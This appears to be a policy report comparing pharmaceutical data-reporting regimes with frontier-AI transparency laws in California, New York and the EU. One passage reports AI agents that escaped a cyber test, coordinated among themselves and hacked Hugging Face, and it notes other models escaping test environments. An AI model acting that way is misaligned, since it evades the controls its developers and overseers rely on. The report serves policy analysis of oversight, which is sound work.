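These are volunteers' opinions about five applications. The interim report doesn't say how many questions assessors avoided having to ask, or give an example of a decision that the data changed, so it is weak evidence that datasets lead to better approvals. It is more useful on practical matters. EMA found no sign that the extra work had harmed the assessments, but it found that the agencies needed more statistical programmers, biostatisticians and specialists in modelling how drugs move through the body, and that few staff knew the data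 standards well. It recommended simple descriptive analyses for every application and deeper ones only where the case was complex or the balance of benefit and risk was in dispute. Psarelli's plans for the next phase added an applicant's failure to cooperate as another reason for deeper analysis.

By December 2025, EMA had selected 13 applications for the pilot. In EMA's *Network Data Steering Group (NDSG)* (2026), the co-chairs of the group that oversees the agency's data work called the pilot successful. The report also covers a parallel pilot using data from tests done before a drug is given to humans, much of it from animals. Companies had sent datasets with 27 applications, and the agencies had analysed 15 of them.

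The European Parliament gave final approval to a reform of EU medicines law on 25 November 2026, and most of it will apply from December 2028, according to EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026), a notice from a European network for research on children's medicines. The European Commission had originally proposed requiring companies to file raw data with every new application. A working draft from the Council of the EU, which represents member states, would have required raw data only when a regulator asked for it (*Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024). The compromise text published by the Council of the EU (2026) dropped the words about a regulator's request and listed "supportive raw data" among the things that accompany an application, but tied the duty to conditions in other articles. In the 2024 draft, one of those articles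 let regulators demand the data "where appropriate". The reform may therefore fall somewhere between the American system and one where companies file raw data only on request.

### Antidepressant trials as filed and as published

The best evidence that a company's summary can mislead comes from comparing what the FDA knew about antidepressants with what doctors could read. Turner, Matthews and colleagues obtained the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, covering 12,564 patients, and searched the medical journals for the same trials (*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, 2008).

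The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and companies or their researchers published 37 of these. The FDA had judged the other 36 negative or questionable, and 22 of them never appeared in a journal. Another 11 appeared in articles that presented the result as positive, often by emphasizing an outcome or a group of patients other than the one in the original plan. Only three were published with results that matched the FDA's judgment. A doctor who read every article would have concluded that 94% of the trials had succeeded (48 of 51), while the FDA's own figure was 51% (38 of 74).

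Leaving out the unpublished trials also made the drugs look more effective. In the FDA's data, the average patient on an antidepressant improved by 0.31 standard deviations more than the average patient on placebo. In the journals, the difference was 0.41, about a third larger. All 12 drugs still beat placebo in the full data. Turner and colleagues could not tell how many trials went unpublished because companies held them back and how many because journals rejected them.

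Turner and colleagues did not use patient-level data, though people often cite their study to argue for it. They used the FDA's written reviews, with one result per trial. They could find the gap because companies must tell the FDA about each trial, and file its protocol, before they know the result. A reader who has a complete list of trials and the outcomes each one planned to measure can see which results are missing and which outcomes researchers replaced. Perfect datasets for only the 38 successful trials would have misled the FDA more than one honest line about each of the 74.

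### Tamiflu

Governments stockpiled the influenza drug Tamiflu (oseltamivir) in the 2000s, partly because they believed it kept patients out of hospital. Much of the support for that belief came from a 2003 article, paid for by the manufacturer, Roche, that pooled ten trials, only two of which had appeared in journals. To check the article, researchers from the Cochrane Collaboration, which reviews medical evidence, needed the study reports for the other eight trials, but Roche held back most of the pages for years. The researchers described the dispute in a 2012 article in *PLoS Medicine* and called for regulators to release such reports.

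In *Open Clinical Trial Data for All?*, Eichler, Abadie and colleagues (2012) answered on behalf of European regulators. They agreed that it was "neither desirable nor realistic to maintain the status quo". They also worried that people outside the agencies could reanalyse the data badly and start health scares, and wanted outside analysts to publish their analysis plans in advance, as companies have to.

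The Cochrane team eventually got more than 100,000 pages of full study reports from EMA and the manufacturers. Their review, *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza* (Jefferson, Jones and colleagues, 2014), included 20 trials of Tamiflu. In adults, the drug shortened symptoms from 7 days to 6.3. The team found no significant effect on hospital admissions. An apparent reduction in pneumonia disappeared in trials that used a more detailed form to diagnose it. The drug also caused nausea in about one in 28 adults who took it and vomiting in about one in 22.

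Dobson, Whitley and colleagues (2015), in *Oseltamivir treatment for influenza in adults*, obtained Roche's patient-level data for nine trials and counted only patients with confirmed influenza. Among them, 0.6% of those on the drug were admitted to hospital, compared with 1.7% of those on placebo. Roche had given money to the foundation that funded the work. The two teams disagreed about which patients to count. Doctors treat patients before they know whether influenza is the cause, which favours counting everyone. Jefferson and colleagues also suspected that the drug lowered patients' antibody levels, which the trials used to confirm infection. If so, the confirmed patients on the drug were no longer comparable with those on placebo. Dobson and colleagues wanted to measure the drug's effect on influenza, which including patients without the disease would obscure.

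The detailed records didn't produce agreement, but they changed the dispute from whether to trust Roche's article to which patients to count, and anyone with the data can work out how much the answer depends on that choice. The two regulators had already differed. The FDA made Roche state on the American label that the drug had not been shown to prevent serious bacterial complications, while the European label cited a reduction in lower respiratory complications. The FDA, which reanalyses patient data, was more sceptical, but one drug is too little evidence to show that its access to data was the reason.

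### Study 329

In the third case, the detail extended to individual patients' records. In the 1990s, the company that is now GSK tested its antidepressant paroxetine on adolescents in a trial called Study 329. Of the 275 participants, 93 took paroxetine, 95 took an older antidepressant and 87 took a placebo. A 2001 article by Keller and colleagues described paroxetine as generally well tolerated and effective.

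*Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015) reanalysed the trial according to its original protocol. Depression scores fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine and by 9.1 on placebo, a difference that chance could easily explain. The earlier article had emphasised measures that were not in the protocol.

The harms were harder to reconstruct. Trial staff describe what happened to a patient in ordinary words, and the company then assigns each event a standard term. GSK's predecessor had coded several cases of suicidal behaviour as "emotional lability". Le Noury and colleagues went back to the forms staff had filled in for each patient and counted 11 adolescents on paroxetine with suicidal or self-injuring behaviour, where the article had listed five. There were no more than two on placebo. A dataset with one row per patient would not have revealed this if it contained only the company's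 terms.

The forms came to about 77,000 pages, which GSK let the team read only through a remote desktop, and going through a third of them took around 1,000 hours. The team also had to judge whether vague notes described suicidal patients, and it knew what it was looking for and which patients had taken the drug. Its count of 11 is therefore less reliable than its finding on depression scores, where the protocol left little room for judgement.

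In 2002 an FDA reviewer classed Study 329 as a failed trial, one that had not shown the drug worked, but the agency took longer to identify the risk of suicidal behaviour. In 2004 it combined 24 trials of antidepressants in more than 4,400 children and adolescents, after asking outside experts to reclassify the events without knowing which treatment each patient had taken. About 4% of the patients on a drug had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% on placebo, and the FDA ordered its strongest type of warning for the labels.

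No single patient's record could have shown this. Depressed teenagers sometimes become suicidal without any medicine, so a doctor who sees it happen to one patient can't tell whether the drug was responsible.

### Notices about single patients

During a drug trial, US rules require the sponsor, usually the company developing the drug, to warn the FDA and the doctors running the trials about serious and unexpected reactions that the drug may have caused. The sponsor has 15 days, or seven if the reaction is fatal or life-threatening. These warnings are much closer to incident reports than to the risk reports that AI developers file before a release, but they show how a regulator can receive a great deal of detail and learn very little from it.

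In an invented trial of an arthritis drug, 1,000 elderly patients take the drug and 1,000 take a placebo. Over a year, 24 patients on the drug have heart attacks, and the sponsor sends the FDA a notice for each, giving the patient's age, medical history, other medicines and laboratory results. The FDA can't tell from these notices whether the drug raised the rate of heart attacks, because they don't show how many would have happened without it. If 24 patients on placebo also had heart attacks, the drug probably doesn't raise the risk. If only ten did, the drug more than doubled the rate, adding 1.4 heart attacks per 100 patients (95% confidence interval, 0.3 to 2.5).

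The FDA's cancer drug office was receiving more than 17,000 single-event safety notices a year. For *The Majority of Expedited Investigational New Drug Safety Reports Are Uninformative* (Jarow, Casak and colleagues, 2016), FDA staff drew a random sample of 160 and judged 22 of them, or 14%, informative. The true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 19%, but even at the top of that range most notices would be uninformative. A more serious limitation is that the researchers set their own standard for what counted as informative while working for the agency that had to read the notices. Cancer is also an extreme case, since trial patients are often very ill and many get worse or die whatever they take.

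Most of the notices in the sample should not have existed under the rules in force. The FDA had changed those rules in September 2010, with effect from March 2011, because sponsors were reporting almost any serious event that they could not prove to be unrelated to the drug. The new rule lets a sponsor report an event only if there is evidence that the drug caused it, and it gives examples of what would count:

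- one case of something uncommon that drugs are well known to cause, such as severe liver injury
- one or more cases of something that is rare in this group of patients and not usually due to drugs, such as a ruptured tendon
- for events that are common in these patients anyway, an analysis of all the cases together which finds that they happen more often on the drug than in a comparison group

The heart attacks fall under the last of these. CTTI (2021), a partnership between the FDA and Duke University that works to improve clinical trials, summarised the change by saying that sponsors should not send urgent reports of individual cases when there is "little reason to believe that the drug caused the event".

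Sponsors kept sending unnecessary safety notices. In Pink Sheet's *Industry Needs To Submit Fewer Safety Reports, US FDA Official Says*, Jarow complained that they "pull the fire alarm" too often. This made sense for sponsors. A sponsor that holds back a notice that turns out to matter may face a lawsuit or an FDA investigation, whereas sending an unnecessary one takes only a little paperwork, and it is the FDA and hundreds of doctors who have to read it. Rules in other countries also gave more weight to the judgement of the doctor treating the patient, so the easiest policy for a company with trials in many countries was to report everything everywhere.

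Some proposed remedies dealt with format. RAPS's *Drug safety reports still uninformative*, from a professional society for regulatory staff, quotes the cancer specialist Apostolia Tsimberidou, who wanted standard electronic forms with fixed terms. In Oncology Practice Management's *FDA perspective on safety reporting of serious adverse events*, FDA official Meredith Chuk described plans for digital notices that would help the agency find real signals and filter out the rest. Better forms make notices quicker to sort and easier to count, but they can't supply the number of heart attacks among patients on placebo.

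The FDA's later guidance concentrated on the pooled analysis. A draft of June 2021 asked sponsors to list in advance the serious events they expected in their patients regardless of the drug, and then to review the totals regularly across all their trials. Someone kept apart from the trial's staff could compare the rate on the drug with the rate on placebo, or the sponsor could predict an overall rate and look at the separate groups only if the total ran well above it. In the arthritis trial, a sponsor that expected heart attacks in 1% of its 2,000 patients would predict 20 but see 34. An excess that large would happen by chance well under one time in 100, so the sponsor would have grounds to find out which patients had taken the drug. FDA (2025) announced the final version that December, and RAPS's *FDA finalizes safety reporting guidances* notes that the agency had revised the approaches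 it recommended for the aggregate analyses.

Under the change, a sponsor analyses the cases itself and reports only when it finds a problem, so the regulator again gets the sponsor's own conclusion. The sponsor could choose a generous expected rate or a narrow definition of a heart attack. The FDA can accept this risk because it gets the datasets later, when the sponsor applies for approval, and can then see whether the sponsor should have reported a problem. That check becomes much weaker once a drug is on sale, because doctors and patients report suspected reactions as they see fit and nobody knows exactly how many people are taking the drug. *Safety Profile of the Trastuzumab-Based ADCs*, a study of European reports on a group of cancer drugs, warns that such data can point to a possible problem but can't measure the risk, since they have no denominator.

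### No fixed dose and no trial population

Some of the experience with drugs applies directly to AI, because testers could regrade Model M's answers much as the FDA can rerun a trial's statistics. AI evaluations have no format as settled as CDISC's, and AI regulators may not have the staff to read what they receive, but these are differences of degree.

The gap that Turner and colleagues found would also appear in AI reports. Drug companies must tell the FDA about a trial before it starts, while an AI developer can run a test on its own computers without telling anyone. If Model M's developer had filed only the three lowest-scoring of its ten runs, with every transcript from those runs, a regulator could have re-marked each answer and still arrived at an average of about 43% instead of 46%. To prevent this, a reporting rule has to require a list of all the tests a developer ran, and preferably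 its test plans beforehand. These would be far shorter than the transcripts.

The analogy with drugs fails when a regulator tries to predict real-world outcomes from test results. In a drug trial, a defined group of patients takes a set dose, and the regulator then approves that dose for similar patients. If 4% of the adolescents in a set of trials become suicidal, about 4% of similar adolescents may do so in ordinary use. The match is never exact, because doctors also prescribe drugs to people who are older or sicker than anyone in the trial. But the regulator knows who was in the trial and can ask how other patients differ from them.

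Language models have no equivalent of a drug's dose. The ability a model shows depends on elicitation, and users will try combinations of prompts and tools that the developer never tested, including tools that did not exist at the time of testing. Model M scored 46% in the developer's setting and 67% with a search tool and no safety training. Both results are correct, but even complete records of both would not be enough to predict what the model would score for a particular user next year.

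Regulators also have no population to sample for severe misuse of an AI model, which would probably come from a very small number of determined people who don't volunteer for studies. Antidepressants, by contrast, cause harm across a broad group of ordinary patients, so a trial of ordinary patients can detect it. Drug regulators faced a similar problem with opioid painkillers that manufacturers design to be hard to abuse. Under FDA guidance, laboratories crush these pills, dissolve them and try to extract the drug, which is very close to red-teaming, rather than relying on patients who take the pills as directed.

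An uplift study most closely resembles a drug trial, because it can assign people to groups at random and it records data for each person. A regulator could reanalyse that data as it would a drug trial's. But uplift studies tend to be small. If 6 of 40 people succeed at a task with the model and 4 of 40 succeed without it, the difference is 5 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 14 points. The studies also have to use harmless substitutes for the dangerous task, and they test one version of a model that the developer may replace within months.

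Denominators matter in AI risk reports too, but they are harder to measure. A developer might report that its filters blocked 300 requests for help with biological weapons in a month. A regulator would need to know whether people made 310 such requests or 3,000. The sponsor of a drug trial can count the patients, but an AI developer can't count the requests its filters missed. It can only estimate their number by sending the filters its own dangerous requests and seeing how many get through.

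## Summary reporting in California and New York

California's and New York's laws on frontier AI mostly require a developer to report its conclusions. The developer writes its own safety rules, tests its models under them and summarises what it found. Drug regulators, by contrast, can ask a company for the records behind its conclusions.

California acted first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

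### What SB 53 requires

California's SB 53, reproduced in full in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025), distinguishes between frontier developers and large frontier developers. A frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The count includes later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

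Only large developers have to publish anything about their risk assessments. A start-up with little revenue that releases a model above the compute threshold has to publish basic facts, such as the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions on use, but it doesn't have to discuss whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

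Each large developer must publish a frontier AI framework that describes its approach to ten topics, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased models and the risks of using models inside the company. The developer must follow the framework and review it every year. If the developer makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

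A large developer must also publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report must summarize the catastrophic risk assessments the developer made under its framework, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps it took to follow the framework. The developer can include these summaries in its system card, the longer document that companies already publish with a new model.

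A developer does not have to publish a report on a model that it uses only internally. Instead, it must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summary is due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and reports to the Office in writing. These summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law.

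A developer may redact published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the original text for five years. But the Act doesn't require a developer to keep test transcripts that it never included in the report.

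The Attorney General can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation, such as failing to publish a required document, breaking its own framework or making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. A false statement is not a violation if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. Employees who work on these risks can report breaches to the Attorney General, and the Act forbids companies from retaliating against them.

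### What counts as a summary

The Act doesn't define "summary". It contains no template or minimum length, and no requirement to give test scores, margins of error, elicitation methods or the number of runs. The developer of the invented Model M might publish this:

> We assessed Model M for the catastrophic risks in our framework. It was below our thresholds for weapons and loss of control but reached our threshold for cyberattacks. An outside firm ran some of the cyberattack tests. Our safety committee reviewed our safeguards and approved the release.

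These four sentences arguably cover all four required subjects. They give a conclusion for each threat but omit the 46% virology score, the run that scored 51% and the 14 questions the model refused to answer. The Attorney General could argue that they contain too little detail to count as a summary, and a court might agree, but the Act contains no standard for deciding this.

The Act requires only a summary of the results, so the developer might not have to disclose that the model had reached a threshold. However, an analysis of the bill by the California Legislature described the report as covering "whether any denoted risk thresholds were attained".

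Developers have even more freedom in what they report about internal use, a term the Act also leaves undefined. They have to summarise "any assessment" they make of the risks from internal use, so a company that rarely assesses those risks has little to send. Its framework must still describe how it assesses them.

No California agency has clear authority under the Act to fill these gaps. The Office of Emergency Services can make rules that let developers follow an equivalent federal law on incident reports, and the Department of Technology can recommend changes to the definitions of who is covered. Neither power extends to the content of a summary. The Legislature wrote in its findings that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" was necessary, but it standardised only the topics that developers have to address, not the evidence they have to give.

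According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the Act streamlined the reports and dropped the duties to disclose testing that were in SB 1047, an earlier bill that Newsom vetoed.

### New York's version

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the amendment replaced much of the act's text with language from California's law.

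METR's guide, updated in July 2026, says that New York's RAISE Act requires a more detailed framework than California's law but is otherwise quite similar. In *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the law firm Morrison Foerster emphasised the closer alignment between the two laws, while noting that differences remained. The text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* confirms that the required framework is more detailed, but the duty to report a model's test results is the same in both states.

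| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | "Describes how" the developer "approaches" ten topics | "Describes in detail how" the developer "handles" the same ten topics |
| Risk assessments and results at release | Summaries | Summaries, in nearly identical words |
| Internal-use summaries | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the developer specifies | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the state office agrees to |
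| Power to add reporting duties | None in the Act | The state office may consider additional requirements |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

New York's words "in detail" apply to a developer's policies. A framework that promised only "appropriate testing for biological risks" might satisfy California but fall short in New York, because a reader couldn't tell what the developer planned to do. After testing Model M, however, the developer could publish the same four sentences in both states. Developers will probably write one framework for the whole country, so New York's wording may also lead to more detailed frameworks in California.

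The power to make rules could matter more, because a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can issue regulations to implement the Act and could use them to explain what "in detail" means. The office may also consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. The Act's examples include giving more information after incidents and sending frameworks to the office, but not reporting evaluation results. A developer could therefore challenge a rule that required it to report every test score, though the Act introduces its examples with "including but not limited to". Large developers will pay the office's costs, so it should be able to hire people to read what they send.

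New York's office can also share internal-use summaries with other government bodies. California's Act provides for sharing incident reports and employees' reports but doesn't mention sharing these summaries. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposed that New York share confidential reports with other states through an existing platform for financial regulators.

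### The case for letting developers summarise

The best defence of these laws starts from the fact that developers know more about their models than officials do. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may lock in rules that don't work if they regulate too early, but may leave the public exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence in the meantime. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies then check their claims.

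Several of the report's contributors have a stake in the subject. Singer also worked on the California policy report that introduced the "trust but verify" approach, and two others have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI. Their argument about expertise is still sound, because a legislator is unlikely to know which of several virology tests best reveals a dangerous ability, while a developer's staff may have spent months finding out.

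Fixed lists of tests also go out of date. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. If a 2024 law had named the six tests on which Gemini 2.5 Pro later appeared to match or beat human experts, the regulator could have seen newer models keep scoring higher and still learned little about whether they could help someone make a weapon.

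Making developers follow their own frameworks also gives the state something to enforce. Suppose a developer promises that outside experts will attack its safeguards before it releases any model that reaches its cyberattack threshold, then skips this step to meet a deadline. The Attorney General only has to prove that the developer broke its promise, not that the model was dangerous. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* notes that much of SB 53 codifies what the major companies already claimed to do. Complying with the law therefore takes little extra work, but the companies can no longer quietly abandon those practices.

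The ban on misleading statements can make even a short summary more informative. In the earlier invented example, an "acceptable risk" verdict lowered the regulator's estimate of the danger only from 10% to about 9%. If the threat of lawsuits and whistleblowers halved the share of dangerous models for which developers would give that verdict, from 90% to 45%, the verdict would lower the estimate to about 5% (0.1 × 0.45, divided by 0.1 × 0.45 + 0.9 × 0.99). Nobody knows how strong the deterrent is in practice, and it doesn't work on a developer that believes its model is safe because its tests were poor.

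There is also a political argument for summary reporting, because a state that asked for far more detail might end up with no reports at all. CSIS observed that the most demanding state proposals failed while more moderate ones became law. Even the moderate ones have opponents. The R Street Institute warned in *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* that detailed transparency reports could expose trade secrets or vulnerabilities and be expensive to produce. SB 53's redaction rules address much of the concern about exposure. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine wrote in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) that both states' laws could be prime targets for a federal challenge, because President Trump had ordered agencies to contest state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard".

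### Developers choose the standard and the evidence

Critics reply that a developer can satisfy these laws by setting itself an easy standard and then choosing what evidence to show. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objected that SB 53 sets no minimum level of safety and is hard to update. The advocacy group wanted agencies to have the power to set and enforce standards. It praised New York's original bill, which required reasonable safeguards and barred developers from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. The 2026 amendment removed that restriction, so much the same criticism now applies to New York's law.

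This is a serious objection, because German banks underestimated defaults even with models that supervisors had approved. Neither California nor New York requires developers to get a framework approved before using it. If Model M came close to the biological threshold, its developer could raise the threshold, publish the change with a justification and report truthfully that the model was below it.

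Making frameworks binding may also make them vaguer. One developer might promise ten runs of every test with search tools and an outside team, while another promises "appropriate testing". If both then skimp on testing, the first has clearly broken its framework, but the second may not have. This gives a cautious company lawyer a reason to delete specific promises. New York's "in detail" requirement discourages this, but only if the state office is willing to reject vague frameworks.

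The penalties are small for companies of this size. Even the smallest large developer takes in about $1.4 million a day, so California's maximum fine for one violation is less than its revenue for one day. Several violations would cost more, and a lawsuit might hurt the company more than the fine by damaging its reputation.

Supporters of the laws can point out that developers can't avoid awkward subjects entirely, since the ten topics include thresholds, outside assessment and internal use. Frameworks are also public, so critics can compare old and new versions and object if a threshold has been weakened. But the "verify" part of "trust but verify" is weaker. SB 53 doesn't give the Office of Emergency Services the power to demand the tests behind a summary or to query a model. The Attorney General could seek those records in a lawsuit, but would first need a reason to sue. Illinois has gone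 further by requiring annual outside audits from 2028.

The Carnegie report acknowledges that SB 53 is only a first step and treats the level of detail in frameworks as something California still has to decide. Bommasani and colleagues, whose 2025 report inspired the law, wanted policymakers to set clear standards to inform what companies disclose.

Agencies with the power to set standards may still update them slowly, as the Federal Reserve did with its loan forms. That supports letting developers choose their tests, but it is a poor reason to let them withhold the results. A state could let each developer choose its tests and still require it to report the score, the number of runs and the elicitation method for each one. That rule would not go out of date when a new test replaced an old one, because it wouldn't name any tests.

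### The first year in California

Much of what developers have filed under SB 53 is secret. A large developer on the default schedule should have sent the Office of Emergency Services three internal-use summaries by the end of September 2026, but the public can't read them. The Office's annual report has to cover only safety incidents, in anonymised and aggregated form. The first report is due on 1 January 2027, and California's list of required reports, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed none filed as of August. So outsiders can't tell how long the summaries were or whether anyone in the Office learned anything from them.

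An incident in July 2026, recounted by Narayan, shows what such a summary might need to cover. OpenAI was testing the cyber abilities of AI agents, most of them copies of an unreleased research model, with some safeguards switched off. The agents found a way to communicate with one another, got onto the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident may not have met SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, which mostly requires death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, and excludes deception in tests designed to provoke it. If it didn't, an internal-use summary would have been the state's main formal source of information. The Act doesn't clearly require that summary to mention the incident, though OpenAI did publish its own account.

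There is little evidence about enforcement. When Newsom announced plans for a stronger law in November, he cited dangerous incidents but no fines or lawsuits under SB 53. It would have been natural to mention a successful case there, so the omission is some evidence that there hadn't been one. There may still have been private warnings or investigations, or disputes over whether a developer had followed its framework.

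Readers can compare the published reports on simple points, such as whether a developer used outside evaluators. Comparing risk is much harder because each company measures its models against its own thresholds. One developer might set its biological threshold at helping a novice make a known pathogen, while another sets its threshold at helping an expert design a new one. Both could report that their models were "below threshold" even if the second model was far more dangerous. SB 53 also does not require the human scores and confidence intervals that some companies left out of their spring 2025 reports.

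Companies could agree on a common format without a law, but they would also need common tests or thresholds. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) made a related criticism of OpenAI's proposal for federal regulation. It argued that the proposal's most important requirements, including comparable transparency reports, depended on prerequisites OpenAI had not stated.

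California's government now wants to rely less on companies' own standards. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), published eight days after the Carnegie report, presents a state report that recommends baseline standards set by "the state, not companies themselves", mandatory independent testing throughout training, development and release, and state power to order a shutdown in an emergency. The announcement attributes the change to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and to fears that AI will soon design its own successors, but doesn't mention uninformative summaries as a reason. The recommendations are therefore better evidence that officials think the danger has grown than that a year of summary reporting failed.

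## Itemised reporting in the European Union

A developer that follows the EU's Code of Practice must report its test results to the regulator, explain how it obtained them and include some of the model's answers. This is much more than the four-sentence summary that might satisfy California's requirements.

### The Act, the Code and the AI Office

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, applies to companies that offer their models in the EU, wherever they have their headquarters. The developer of a model that poses systemic risk must evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, keep the model secure and report serious incidents. The Act sets out these duties in a few lines and does not specify how much a company has to show the regulator. The duties took effect in August 2025, but developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

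Companies can meet the duties by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues. It sets out ten commitments on severe risks, including one to write a Model Report. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign.

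Signing the Code of Practice does not prove that a company has complied with the AI Act. *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), a commentary by Henry Papadatos in AI Frontiers, says signatories gain a "presumption of conformity" with the Act, but the Code states that following it is not "conclusive evidence of compliance".

The AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, receives the Model Reports and enforces the Act. Since 2 August 2026 it has had three main powers, which *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph 2026) describes as steps of increasing severity. It can demand documents and information. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. And it can order a company to reduce a risk or, in extreme cases, withdraw the model. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its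 worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €10 billion in turnover the maximum is €300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. The Commission can also fine companies for false, incomplete or misleading answers to its requests (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

### What goes into a Model Report

A Model Report must cover at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large groups or important decision-makers. It must also cover any other systemic risks the developer identifies. The Code sets out the report's contents and the rules for filing it in seven measures (7.1 to 7.7).

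Under Measure 7.1, the developer describes the model's design, training and abilities in general terms, how people use it, and how its versions differ in risk. The developer also states how it wants the model to behave, including which topics the model should refuse to discuss. It supplies the system prompt, which is the set of standing instructions the model receives before a user's first message. For the invented Model M, this information would show whether customers can use a version with a search tool. The developer's virology test did not test the model with one.

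Under Measure 7.2, the developer gives a "detailed justification" for its conclusion that the risks are acceptable. It has to explain its safety margin, which is the distance it keeps from an unacceptable level of risk in case its tests underestimated the model, the model's abilities grow or someone gets round the safeguards. The Code doesn't specify how large the margin must be. Model M scored 46%, four points below the limit, with a margin of error of about ten points. To allow for that error alone, its developer would have wanted a score of about 40% or less. It could still argue that four points were enough, but it would have to do so in writing.

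The developer must also describe foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. Model M's developer might write that its conclusion depends on outsiders not finding a reliable way past the model's refusals. If someone publishes such a method a month later, the AI Office can ask why the company hasn't revised its report. The developer must also forecast in its framework when a model will reach the next level of risk, and the AI Office can later check these forecasts against events.

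Under Measure 7.3, which covers most of the evidence, the developer has to provide all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks. For each evaluation, it describes the tasks, the scoring and how testers elicited the model's abilities. It compares the scores with human scores where possible, and across versions of the model. It also has to compare the risk when safeguards are in place with the risk when testers have elicited the model's full ability.

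The Code sets a standard for the tests as well as the report. Developers must elicit a model's capabilities at least as well as the relevant attackers could, and with at least the tools that users are likely to have. If customers could give Model M a search tool, its developer could not have tested it with only one attempt per question and no search tool. The developer would probably have found the 67% score that, in the earlier example, the regulator's testers found only when they got direct access.

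Developers can still report some of these items vaguely. A developer has to estimate the probability and severity of each risk, but it may express the estimate as a single word such as "moderate". The Code doesn't explicitly require confidence intervals, though it lists sample size and statistical significance among the ways to show that a test is sound. Since the developer decides which results are "relevant", it could leave out an unfavourable test by calling it a trial run.

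The same measure covers safeguards and their limitations, security against theft, and the developer's plans for the model over the next six months.

Measure 7.4 also requires reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers, as far as confidentiality allows. A developer normally has to use independent evaluators. It must describe what access they had. If it searched for qualified evaluators and found none, it must explain this and allow for the extra uncertainty.

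Measure 7.5 covers developments that could change the risks more widely, such as a cheaper training method or a model whose written reasoning has become harder for people to follow.

Under Measure 7.6, the developer must update the report when it has reason to believe that its justification has become materially weaker, for example after a serious incident or the addition of new tools. It must also update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, unless their abilities are unchanged or a more capable model is less than a month away. Each update lists the changes and the reasons for them, so the AI Office can see if a conclusion stayed the same while the evidence for it weakened.

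Measure 7.7 requires companies to give the AI Office the full report by the time the model goes on the market, with no redactions except those that national security laws require. If the Office considers a company to be acting in good faith, the company can send an interim report with the justification and the wider developments, and supply the rest up to 15 business days later. The evidence may arrive three weeks after the public starts using the model, whereas a drug regulator receives the evidence before deciding whether to allow a drug on the market.

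### Small firms and "similarly safe" models

Small and medium-sized companies, and the slightly larger ones that the EU calls small mid-caps, may reduce the detail in a Model Report "to the extent necessary to reflect size and capacity constraints". They still have to cover the same subjects, whereas a start-up in California with little revenue doesn't have to publish a risk assessment at all. The concession spares small firms a burden designed for much larger ones, but a company's size doesn't reliably indicate how dangerous its model is. The Code doesn't specify which details a small firm can leave out.

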